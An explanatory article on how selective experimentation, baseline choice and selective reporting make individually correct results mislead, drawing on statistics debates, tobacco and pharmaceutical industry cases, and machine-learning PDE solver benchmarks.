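# How selective experimentation and reporting turn individually correct results into misleading conclusions

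## How correct results can support a false conclusion

Selective experimentation and reporting can make a body of research misleading even when every experiment in it is sound. People who judge a scientific claim usually check the experiments its supporters present. But whoever did the work also chose which experiments to run, what to compare against, how to analyse the data and which results to show. Those choices can bias the overall evidence without making any single result incorrect. *Selection* is any choice, by a person or a system, that determines which experiments, comparisons, analyses or results reach the reader. An *individually correct result* is one whose data, code and calculation hold up when someone checks that experiment alone.

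Statisticians and medical researchers have long known this problem by names such as cherry-picking, data dredging and significance chasing. In 2016 the American Statistical Association adopted a statement on the use of the p-value, a common statistic explained below, and one of the statement's six principles addresses selection. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) reports that the experts who drafted it argued at length, including over how to treat multiple comparisons. They nevertheless agreed that when researchers choose what to present based on the results, readers cannot properly interpret those results unless they know about the choice and the reasons for it. The statement therefore asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every decision about data collection, every analysis and every p-value they computed.

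### What a check covers

Someone checking a single experiment can look for signs of fabrication in the raw data, rerun the code and redo the arithmetic. These checks give the same result whether the experiment was the only one run or the best of a hundred.

Repeating the experiment with new subjects or samples is a stronger check, because a result that arose by chance will usually shrink or disappear. But a repeat normally keeps the original design, so if the first researcher compared a new method with a weak alternative, the second will do the same and get the same favorable result. A single failed repeat is also hard to interpret. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if two studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases, one will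 detect it and the other won't, which many readers would take for a contradiction.

Selection can leave every reported number correct, unlike fabrication and coding error. In fabrication someone invents or alters data, and in a coding error the program computes something other than what the paper describes. Both make at least one reported result wrong, so a patient check of that result may reveal the fault.

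Selective reporting can mislead readers just as much when no one intends to deceive them, although intent does matter for blame. A researcher may suspect a faulty setup and try again when a run fails, but see no reason to recheck a run that succeeds. Each decision is sensible on its own, but after a year the finished work includes successes from first, second and third attempts and very few failures.

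### The four points of choice

Suppose a company wants to show that its fertiliser works. It might choose to run trials only on exhausted soil, where almost any fertiliser helps, even though most of its customers farm better soil. The results would be accurate for exhausted soil but a poor guide for most buyers.

The company also chooses the **baseline**, or comparator, which is the existing method or treatment that the new one is compared with. The product may look excellent compared with bare ground but be no better than a rival's fertiliser at full dose. Both results are correct, so the company is still reporting a true result if it publishes only the comparison with bare ground.

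The company also chooses **the analysis**. It can measure the crop's weight, its height or the number of ears. It can keep the flooded plots or drop them, and adjust for rainfall or not. These choices alone allow twelve analyses of one harvest, most of them defensible. If the analyst picks one after looking at the harvest, the published analysis is only one of many that might have been published. Statisticians call this forking paths. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis, design and analysis plan before anyone knows the results.

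Last, the company decides **which results to report**. It may have planted on sixty farms but report only three. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often than other studies. Outcome reporting bias occurs within a study, when researchers measure several outcomes and report only the favourable ones.

A complete record of the work would expose some of these choices better than others. It would include discarded analyses and unpublished trials, which an inspector could in principle request, but not the trial on good soil that the company never planned. The description of the method does state which soil and rival the company chose, so a reader who knows farming can object to those choices.

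Selection can also favour finding no effect. A manufacturer whose product is accused of causing harm, for example, may prefer studies that find none. Greenland and colleagues point out that sponsors can have this incentive, and that some empirical studies have found smaller estimates and more "nonsignificant" results in publications funded by such sponsors.

### Basic statistical terms

Most of the studies in this field start from a *null hypothesis*, usually the assumption that a treatment makes no difference.

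- A **p-value** is the probability of data at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the data observed, if that hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the analysis were true. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.
- A **false positive** is a positive test result where no real effect exists. A test with a 5% false-positive rate gives one in about every twenty trials of something useless.
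- **Statistical power** is the probability that a test comes out positive if an effect of a stated size does exist.
- **Effect size** is how large the difference is, for instance in tonnes per hectare. A big enough trial can yield a tiny p-value for a difference that no farmer would care about.
- A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds one gave the first hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

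Greenland and colleagues stress that "all the other assumptions" in the first definition include one about how the analysis was conducted, namely that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value of 0.01 may be small because the fertiliser works or because someone selected it for being small, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

### Three positive results out of sixty

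The company now shows a buyer three farm trials, all positive. The buyer's statistician confirms the data, the code and the arithmetic. Each trial used a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, and chance errors on one farm are independent of those on another.

If the company ran only these three trials, a working fertiliser would produce three positives with probability 0.8³, or 51%. A useless one would do so with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. The likelihood ratio is

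(0.8 / 0.05)³ = 16³ = 4,096.

A buyer who began at ten to one against the fertiliser should end at about 410 to one in its favour.

Suppose instead that the company ran sixty trials, with the rule that it would show three positives if it had them. The buyer then learns only that the company found at least three. A useless fertiliser gives three false positives in sixty trials on average. It gives none about 5% of the time, exactly one 15% and exactly two 23%, which leaves a 58% chance of three or more. A working fertiliser is practically certain to give at least three. The company is therefore only about 1 / 0.58, or 1.7, times as likely to have three positives to show if the fertiliser works, and the same buyer should still put the odds at nearly six to one against it working.

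| Trials run | Chance that a useless fertiliser yields at least three positives | Likelihood ratio from three shown positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0125% | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 60 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 88% | 1.1 |

The statistician's check gives the same answer in every row, so the buyer has to consider both the contents of the trials and the rule the company followed in reporting them.

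In practice the buyer rarely knows the rule, and even a little doubt about it greatly weakens the evidence. If a buyer is 90% confident that the company ran just three trials and gives a 10% chance to sixty, the ratio drops from the thousands to just under ten. A useless fertiliser almost never succeeds three times out of three, so if the fertiliser is useless, the results almost certainly came from sixty trials.

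Opening the files would settle the matter. If they held three positives and fifty-seven failures, the full record would count against the fertiliser by a factor of about 10³⁵, because a product that passes 80% of its tests would almost never fail fifty-seven times in sixty. If they held forty-eight positives, the record would favour the fertiliser just as decisively. A new season on the same three farms would also help, because a useless fertiliser would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of repeating all three successes. Repeating the trials works here because the selection relied on luck, but it would not correct a trial that compared the product with bare ground.

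### The dispute over selection and evidence

The arithmetic above is not controversial, but statisticians have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether it matters how a researcher came to collect the data or pick the hypothesis, once all the data are available.

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the method would very likely have given a worse result for the claim had it been false. Her example is a clinical trial that finds no benefit. The investigator then searches the data by age, sex, employment and medical condition, and tries different measures of benefit, until some group of treated patients does better than its controls. The data may fit the new claim very well, but such a search would probably have found a group like this even if the drug did nothing, so for Mayo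 the claim has passed no serious test. She compares the investigator to a marksman who draws the target around a cluster of bullet holes.

The opposing position is the likelihood principle. *The likelihood principle* reproduces a 1988 passage in which Berger and Wolpert say that all the evidence an experiment gives about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood function for the data obtained, which describes how probable those data are under each possible value of the quantity. On this view, results that might have occurred but did not are irrelevant, so error rates, which depend on such results, do not measure evidence.

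The standard test case is optional stopping, in which a researcher keeps adding observations and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. If she continues long enough, she is certain to reach significance even when the null hypothesis is true. Mayo notes that the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting alternative to the null hypothesis is exp(z²/2), where z is the distance of the observed mean from the null value in standard errors. At the 5% threshold, z is 1.96 and the ratio is about 6.8, whether the researcher fixed her sample size in advance or stopped when she reached significance. Mayo regards this indifference to the stopping rule as the defect of the method, while adherents of the likelihood principle regard it as correct.

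The adherents can fairly reply that the best-fitting alternative is itself chosen after seeing the data. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher names one specific alternative beforehand, the chance that the ratio ever reaches *k* in favour of that alternative is at most 1/*k*, however long she samples. That answers much of the worry about stopping, but it does not help with the clinical trial, where the hypothesis came from the data. There a Bayesian, who revises prior probabilities by the likelihood ratio, can give the hypothesis a low prior. Mayo objects that the problem is what the test was able to detect, since even a believable claim can be badly tested.

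The dispute over stopping rules matters less than it seems when a reader sees only part of the record. The statistician Peter Armitage agreed in 1959 that likelihood ratios do not depend on a stopping rule. But he also warned that if a man deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that" (quoted in *Who is allowed to cheat*, 2013).

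The Bayesian literature reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, describes the traditional position that Bayesian methods are immune to selection because they already condition on the data. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, explains that a prior has to be the odds at which one would bet now, so later data cannot revise it as a prior. If a buyer knows beforehand how rare good fertilisers are, and then sees all the data on the most promising of many, that prior knowledge already corrects for the selection.

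Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows when selection does affect a Bayesian analysis. If the unknown quantity is fixed while the data are selected, the analyst has to treat the data as truncated. In the fertiliser case, this means dividing the probability of a published result by the probability that a trial gets published. If the company repeats trials of one product until one is positive and publishes only that one, this gives 0.8/0.8 for a working fertiliser and 0.05/0.05 for a useless one. Both equal 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the published trial provides no evidence about whether the fertiliser works. The ratio in the last column of the table approaches 1 as the number of trials grows.

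An adherent of the likelihood principle who has all sixty trials needs no correction, because the failures are in the data. If only three trials are available, both the adherent and Mayo need to know how they were chosen. They still differ over why selection is objectionable. In a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement, Mayo (2017) observes that the same flexibility can distort likelihood ratios and Bayesian updating as well as p-values, but that only those who think error rates matter can object directly that the researcher has lost control of the error rate.

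Automated researchers make this problem pressing. These AI agents design, run and write up experiments with little human help, and they can produce more experiments than anyone will read. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) already describes their use on ten alignment failures, cases in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people could combine such research into a catastrophically mistaken judgement that a system is safe, even if each piece of evidence is correct and no agent is trying to deceive them. The paper attributes this risk to correlated uncertainties in the separate results.

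## Choosing which experiments are run: tobacco research and industry funding

The fertiliser company in the last example misled its buyer by running sixty trials and showing three. A sponsor can also mislead people by choosing which research to fund and which to publicise, even when the researchers work honestly and publish all their results. American tobacco companies did both from the 1950s onwards, and philosophers of science have since modelled their methods mathematically.

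### How the tobacco industry used genuine research

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, ran an article on cigarettes and cancer. The next year doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts the industry's response, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history *Merchants of Doubt*. The heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and in 1954 they put a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, in charge of a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The firm's John Hill came up with the idea of sponsoring science. According to the historian Allan Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, Hill thought sponsorship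 was the best publicity available, and it also implied that the existing studies were inadequate.

In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up favourable research and questioned the rest. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His methods were sound and the link is real, but the companies could use his findings to draw attention away from cigarettes. The industry also circulated weaker material in a newsletter for physicians and researchers. Michaels, in a National Academies publication, gives "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" as one of its stories.

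The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks, so this was not an innocent mistake. It is harder to tell how much the research programme delayed regulation, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the industry gave politicians a lot of money, which may also have delayed it. Weatherall and colleagues built their model partly for this reason, since they could remove the propagandist from a simulation and see what changed.

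### A model with scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

Suppose doctors have an old treatment, A, which works half the time, and a new one, B, which works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists know only that B's success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random credence between 0 and 1, which is the probability they assign to B being better. The policymakers start sceptical, with credences below 0.5. Each round goes as follows.

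1. Every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it on *n* subjects. The others stay with A and learn nothing new about B.
2. The scientists update their credences by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
3. The policymakers, who run no experiments, update in the same way on the results of the scientists they follow.
4. The propagandist, who wants them to prefer A, shows every policymaker some further results.

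Weatherall and colleagues give the propagandist one of two strategies. In *biased production*, the propagandist runs studies of B using the same methods as the scientists, and shares only those in which B did worse than A. In *selective sharing*, the propagandist runs no studies, but searches the scientists' results each round and passes on the ones that happen to favour A. Nobody falsifies results under either strategy, and under selective sharing nobody withholds any from the scientific record.

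Each setting was simulated a thousand times, with between 4 and 50 scientists, and the policymakers' beliefs were checked once all the scientists were at least 99% sure that B was better. The policymakers were only slightly less sure than the scientists when there was no propagandist, but were often nearly certain that B was worse when there was one.

For selective sharing, the authors describe the average movement of a policymaker's credence *B* from one round *t* to the next as

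*B*ₜ₊₁ = *Y*_P × *Y*_S × *B*ₜ

where *Y*_S is the effect of the scientists, always above 1, and *Y*_P is the effect of the propagandist, always below 1. If the product is below 1, credence in the better treatment falls, and a long scientific debate gives the propagandist more time. If the product is above 1, the propagandist can only slow the policymakers down.

The propagandist is more effective when the difference between the treatments is small or the studies are small, because more studies then reach the wrong conclusion by chance. It also helps if each policymaker follows few scientists. Adding scientists always helps the policymakers when the propagandist has to produce the studies, but often hurts them when the propagandist selectively shares scientists' results. If the field grows from ten scientists to fifty, a policymaker who follows five still hears from five, but the propagandist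 has five times as many results to search.

Policymakers in these simulations count some results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist, but this doesn't fully explain why selective sharing works. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting, the pattern stayed much the same, though the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who followed many scientists.

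Selective reporting can also do harm without bad intentions. In another version of the model, the propagandist was replaced with a journalist who, for balance, reported one result for each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picked two results at random, and often much more slowly.

### Splitting one sample into many studies

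A propagandist with a fixed budget does best to run the smallest studies possible. If B works with probability *p*, the chance that fewer than half of *n* subjects succeed is, for even *n*,

P(*x* < *n*/2) = Σ *n*! / (*i*!(*n* − *i*)!) × *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *n*/2 − 1.

With *p* at 55%, a thousand subjects give the following.

| Subjects per study | Chance that B looks worse than A | Studies from 1,000 subjects | Expected misleading studies |
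|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1,000 | 450 |
| 10 | 26% | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | 13% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1 | 0.0007 |

A propagandist who runs a hundred small studies will have about 26 results to share, each individually correct, while a single large study will almost certainly produce none.

These 26 studies can badly mislead a policymaker. A policymaker in the model considers only two possible success rates, 55% and 45%, so each success multiplies the odds on B by 0.55/0.45 and each failure divides them by the same amount. The full thousand subjects would give about 550 successes and 450 failures, which favours B by about 500 million to one. The 26 studies have 260 subjects and about 91 successes in total, which, taken at face value, favours A by about six million to one.

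Repeating one of these studies with ten new subjects would not help much. B would again succeed in fewer than half the subjects 26% of the time, and in exactly half 23% of the time, so the result would favour B only about half the time. A repeat with a thousand subjects would almost certainly expose the error.

Larger studies are not always a remedy, however. Weatherall and colleagues point out that when B is better by only about a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of a misleading result rises with *n* throughout the range they examined, up to a thousand. Small studies often end in an exact tie, which is useless to a propagandist, and ties become rarer as studies grow. A misleading result is also more persuasive when it comes from a larger study.

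### What the model assumes about readers

The policymakers in the model apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result, but they never consider why someone is showing it to them.

Suppose instead that a policymaker knows the propagandist ran a hundred studies of ten subjects each and shared every one that favoured A. If B were worse, with a 45% success rate, about 50 of the hundred studies should have favoured A, but only 26 did. Once the policymaker allows for the 74 missing studies, the evidence favours B by about a million to one.

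Weatherall and colleagues accept that readers might adjust in this way, and credit David Manheim's comment on their paper for the suggestion. They leave the details to later work, and warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised. A reader also needs to know how many studies there were. Finding out is much easier under selective sharing, because the scientists' other results are available and someone can pool them in a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines all the studies on a question. Under biased production, the missing studies are in the sponsor's files, as with unpublished drug trials.

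The model describes well what can happen to readers who trust each source, but it is unreliable for suspicious readers with access to the literature. The doctors and journalists who received the 1954 pamphlet probably included both kinds of reader.

### Paying for methods that already favour the sponsor

Pooling the studies works in the model because all the scientists use the same method, so their chance errors cancel out. Pooling fails if the sponsor has changed which methods scientists use. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that sponsors can do this without influencing any individual scientist. The sponsor finds honest researchers whose methods already give results it likes, and pays them to do more research with those methods.

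Their case is a class of heart drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Arrhythmias are common during and soon after heart attacks and often precede early death, so in the 1970s it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives (Hampton, 2015, *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*). The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned in 1979 that the drugs could sometimes make arrhythmias worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias. Suppression was a *surrogate endpoint*, something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Trials of suppression took days or weeks, while trials of survival took years.

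Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also convened a conference on how regulators should evaluate antiarrhythmic drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views as before he took industry money, but he could now publish far more. During the 1980s arrhythmia suppression became the default measure, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

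A statistician who checked the earlier trials would have found that the drugs did suppress arrhythmias. A cardiologist who read the methods could have objected to the endpoint, as Lown's group in effect did. Holman and Bruner acknowledge conflicts of interest but don't think they were the main cause, noting that many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. But suppression trials were quick and cheap, so the method might have spread to some extent even without any sponsor.

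To isolate the effect of funding, Holman and Bruner simulated twenty scientists whom money cannot influence. The drug has a 45% success rate, compared with 50% for withholding treatment, but each scientist's method has its own bias, so to some of them the drug looks better than it is. A company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%. Scientists run between 50 and 100 trials per round on their own, and funding adds 20 or 100 more. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing one. The probability of being copied is proportional to the number of trials a scientist runs. Someone who goes from 50 trials to 150 therefore influences colleagues more and also trains three times as many successors.

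Even without a company, the community settled on the right answer less often as its methods became more varied. Company funding made this worse, and the harm grew with the amount of funding. When everyone used the same method, the company couldn't select scientists by method, so its money had no effect. Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funds the most productive scientists. If the agency counted trials that the company had paid for, its funding made the bias worse because it rewarded the same people a second time. If the agency ignored those trials, its funding helped considerably.

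### Replies and later models

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows every scientist's bias from the start, which no real company could. They suspected that this assumption was producing the result. In their own model, the company starts without knowing the biases, funds some of a hundred scientists, and becomes more likely to fund a scientist again when the results suit it. To their surprise, the company still disrupted the scientific consensus, and when methods varied enough, it could lead most scientists to the wrong conclusion. However, it had to choose scientists at random half the time to avoid committing too early to those who had produced favorable results by luck.

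They also added a funder that picks scientists at random, which counteracted much of the bias, and they suggest exploring a partial lottery for research grants. But their scientists' methods point to the truth on average, so a random sample of them will usually do so too. In cardiology around 1986, when arrhythmia suppression was already the default measure, a lottery would mostly have funded more trials of arrhythmia suppression. They also did not test a merit-based funder in the same model, so the two policies still lack a direct comparison.

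Regulation might restrict the company's choice instead. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market limit industrial selection by reducing the diversity of methods. That fits Holman and Bruner's result for identical methods, but it depends on the regulator requiring a good method. The US Food and Drug Administration oversaw the anti-arrhythmic drugs throughout, and industrial selection still occurred.

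Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also cite evidence from outside the simulations, in meta-analyses of clinical research. Industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor significantly more often than independent ones do, yet they score at least as well on standard checks of quality. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would other choices that those checks miss, such as which drug a sponsor uses for comparison.

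Holman and Bruner's best policy, in which the agency ignores company-funded work, only works if the agency knows which work companies funded. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, suggest that this would be difficult to find out. They examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Their definition of a tie is broad, since one author's recent collaboration with a company employee is enough, but public records also miss a lot of funding. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

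### Paying for other topics

A sponsor can also choose between topics, as the tobacco companies did with asbestos. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on the benefits of exercise. Critics worried that people who heard a lot about inactivity would blame sugary drinks less for obesity. They did not accuse the scientists of bad work, and exercise does affect health.

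O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Their simplest example is someone who is sneezing and may have a cold. If she learns that the pollen count is high, she should think a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. In the same way, strong evidence that inactivity causes obesity can rationally lower someone's estimate of how much sugary drinks contribute. Equally thorough research on sugary drinks would help, but larger samples would not, because none of the results came about by chance.

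Competing industries can each fund research into the harms of the other's products. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking sugar to heart disease.

In a possible modern case, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms caused by the companies' own products. They say this pattern is consistent with companies directing attention towards users, but that they cannot establish this from their data. Industry ties may have changed what scientists chose to study, or companies may have picked scientists who were already studying users. The second would be industrial selection by topic, which would not require any scientist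 to change a research plan.

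## Choosing what to compare against: antipsychotic trials and machine-learning solvers

Sponsors of drug trials can also choose the baseline, meaning both the rival drug and its dose. Software developers similarly choose which program to compare theirs against. A baseline is weak if a better one is available or if the researcher has set it up badly.

### Antipsychotics that beat each other

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling second-generation antipsychotics, a newer class of drugs for schizophrenia, and testing them against one another in trials. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected reports of these trials from the medical database MEDLINE up to September 2003, and from conferences that team members had attended. They found 42 reports. The maker of one of the drugs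 had wholly or partly funded 32, and 30 of those had abstracts.

The team replaced the drug names in these abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and they never disagreed. In their judgment, 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

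Trials of the same two drugs, such as olanzapine and risperidone, reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker paid. Companies with better drugs have more reason to pay for trials, which might explain some of the sponsors' wins, but it can't explain these reversals.

Heres and a colleague read the full reports for possible causes, and dose was a prominent one. Studies in the mid-1990s had indicated that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders without working better. The manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials gave too little olanzapine, capping it at 15 mg although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In a short trial, patients may also spend more days at an effective dose of olanzapine than of risperidone, because doctors can start olanzapine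 at full strength but have to raise risperidone in steps.

Entry criteria could also bias a trial against the older drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs arrived, so some volunteers might already have tried it without success. Trial teams seldom stated whether they had excluded such patients. Some teams also described results that suited the sponsor in detail, but mentioned other results in only a sentence at the end or omitted them.

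Heres and colleagues stressed that all this is speculative, because only a new trial without the suspected fault could show how much it had mattered. They thought most of the problems were subtle, and they did not accuse the companies of trying to mislead anyone. They also found that industry trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients per group. One remedy they suggested was to ask the rival manufacturer what dose of its drug to use.

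*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than risperidone, and both did better than quetiapine, so the ranking was no longer circular. Clozapine did better than risperidone at doses above 400 mg a day, which fits the complaint by Heres and colleagues that several trials had kept the average clozapine dose below that level. Pooling helps when rival companies' biases point in opposite directions, but it helps less if most of the trials of a drug come from its competitors.

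### Why solvers need comparing at equal accuracy

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as pressure or temperature varies across space and time. Engineers use these equations to predict things like how air flows over a wing, but can rarely solve them exactly. A standard solver typically divides the space into a grid and moves forward in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. In a typical two-dimensional flow, halving the grid spacing requires four times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so the solver does eight times as much computation.

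A machine-learning solver is usually a neural network trained on solutions from a standard solver. It can predict new solutions very quickly, but less accurately. If a researcher times it against the standard solver running at full accuracy, some of the speed-up may come from accepting a worse answer. The standard solver can also gain speed by giving up accuracy. The one in the example above would run 64 times faster on a grid four times coarser in each direction.

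McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, therefore set two rules for a fair comparison:

- **Equal accuracy or equal runtime.** The researcher coarsens the standard solver until it matches the new method on one of the two, or shows that any further coarsening would make it less accurate than the new method.
- **An efficient baseline.** The standard method has to be among the best for that particular equation, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower.

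They also advise researchers to be wary of comparing a network trained for one problem with general-purpose software, which gives up some speed to handle many problems. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of hardware and report how many times someone would have to use the network before the computing time it saves makes up for the time spent training it.

Suppose the best available solver takes 1 second to reach a given accuracy, an older solver takes 200 seconds, and a new method takes 2 seconds. The new method is 100 times faster than the older solver but only half as fast as the best one. Anyone who reruns the published comparison will confirm the factor of 100, but they can't find out that the new method is slower than the best solver unless they know about that solver.

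Something similar happened with a highly cited machine-learning method for two-dimensional fluid flow. Its developers compared it with a standard method at equal accuracy and reported speed-ups of 40 to 80 times. McGreivy and Hakim found that another standard method was over 80 times faster than the one used in the comparison, and therefore slightly faster than the learned solver. The developers had also compared a similar learned solver with a stronger baseline, and found that the baseline was faster.

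### The 2024 review of machine-learning solvers

McGreivy and Hakim wanted to know how common weak baselines were in research on fluids and related problems. Their search, which ended in April 2023, covered the publications of 258 researchers and the articles citing two key papers, and it yielded 358 candidate articles. Of these, 82 used machine learning to solve a relevant equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard method.

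Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed that machine learning won, four that it lost, and two reported similar or mixed performance. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and two were doubtful. In their table of verdicts, about 40 broke the equal-accuracy rule and 25 used an inefficient baseline, and some did both. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

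These verdicts depend on the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also wrote to each article's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 articles. In seven replies the authors agreed, in six they disagreed and in two they added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six verdicts as a result.

They then tested the machine-learning methods from ten articles against stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method now beat the machine-learning one. The table shows six of the ten.

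| Problem | Original comparison | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (Fourier neural operator) | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (the case described above) | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves (speed) | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
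| Burgers' equation (number of unknowns needed) | 4 to 8 times fewer | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

They mostly chose highly cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Specialists have spent decades refining methods for such problems, so the reversals may be less common for complicated shapes in three dimensions.

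The Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to map one function to another, shows how much the baseline affects practical advice. Its developers timed it at 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a fine grid. That is a factor of 440, and *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) points out that this is the only measured benchmark behind the claim of "up to three orders of magnitude". It also leaves out about 12 hours for generating data and training. McGreivy and Hakim give an equation for the number of uses, *N*, at which a network recovers such costs:

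C_data + C_train + *N* × t_B / *s* = *N* × t_B

Here C_data is the time to generate the data, C_train is the time to train the network, t_B is the baseline's time per solution at the same accuracy, and *s* is the network's speed-up over the baseline. If we accept the published comparison, the network makes up for 12 hours of preparation after about 20,000 uses. If it is only 7 times faster than a good baseline, that baseline takes about 0.035 seconds per solution, and the network needs about 1.4 million uses to do so.

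### Evidence that unfavourable comparisons go unreported

McGreivy and Hakim found few reports of machine-learning solvers performing worse than standard ones, and suspected that researchers were leaving such results out. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. Some articles in the main review gave runtimes for certain equations but not others. Three compared their solver with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results section or appendix.

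Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equation itself, are usually much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. McGreivy and Hakim gathered 60 articles about these networks whose authors had run a standard solver to measure accuracy, and so must have seen how fast it was. Only 5 of the 60 (8%) mentioned relative speed or the computation required in the abstract, and 7 (12%) mentioned it anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 (80%) included the claim in the abstract.

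This is strong evidence that researchers report speed when it favours them, but weaker evidence that they hide it when it doesn't. They may omit the speed of a physics-informed network because their readers already know it is slow. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof. The effect on a newcomer to the field is much the same, because nearly all the comparisons in abstracts are favourable.

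### Replies and later tests

Johannes Brandstetter, who co-authored one of the ten retested articles, published a short response the same year, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (Brandstetter, 2024). He accepts that the analysis revealed difficulties with fair comparison, but still considers machine-learning solvers promising and calls for stronger benchmark problems.

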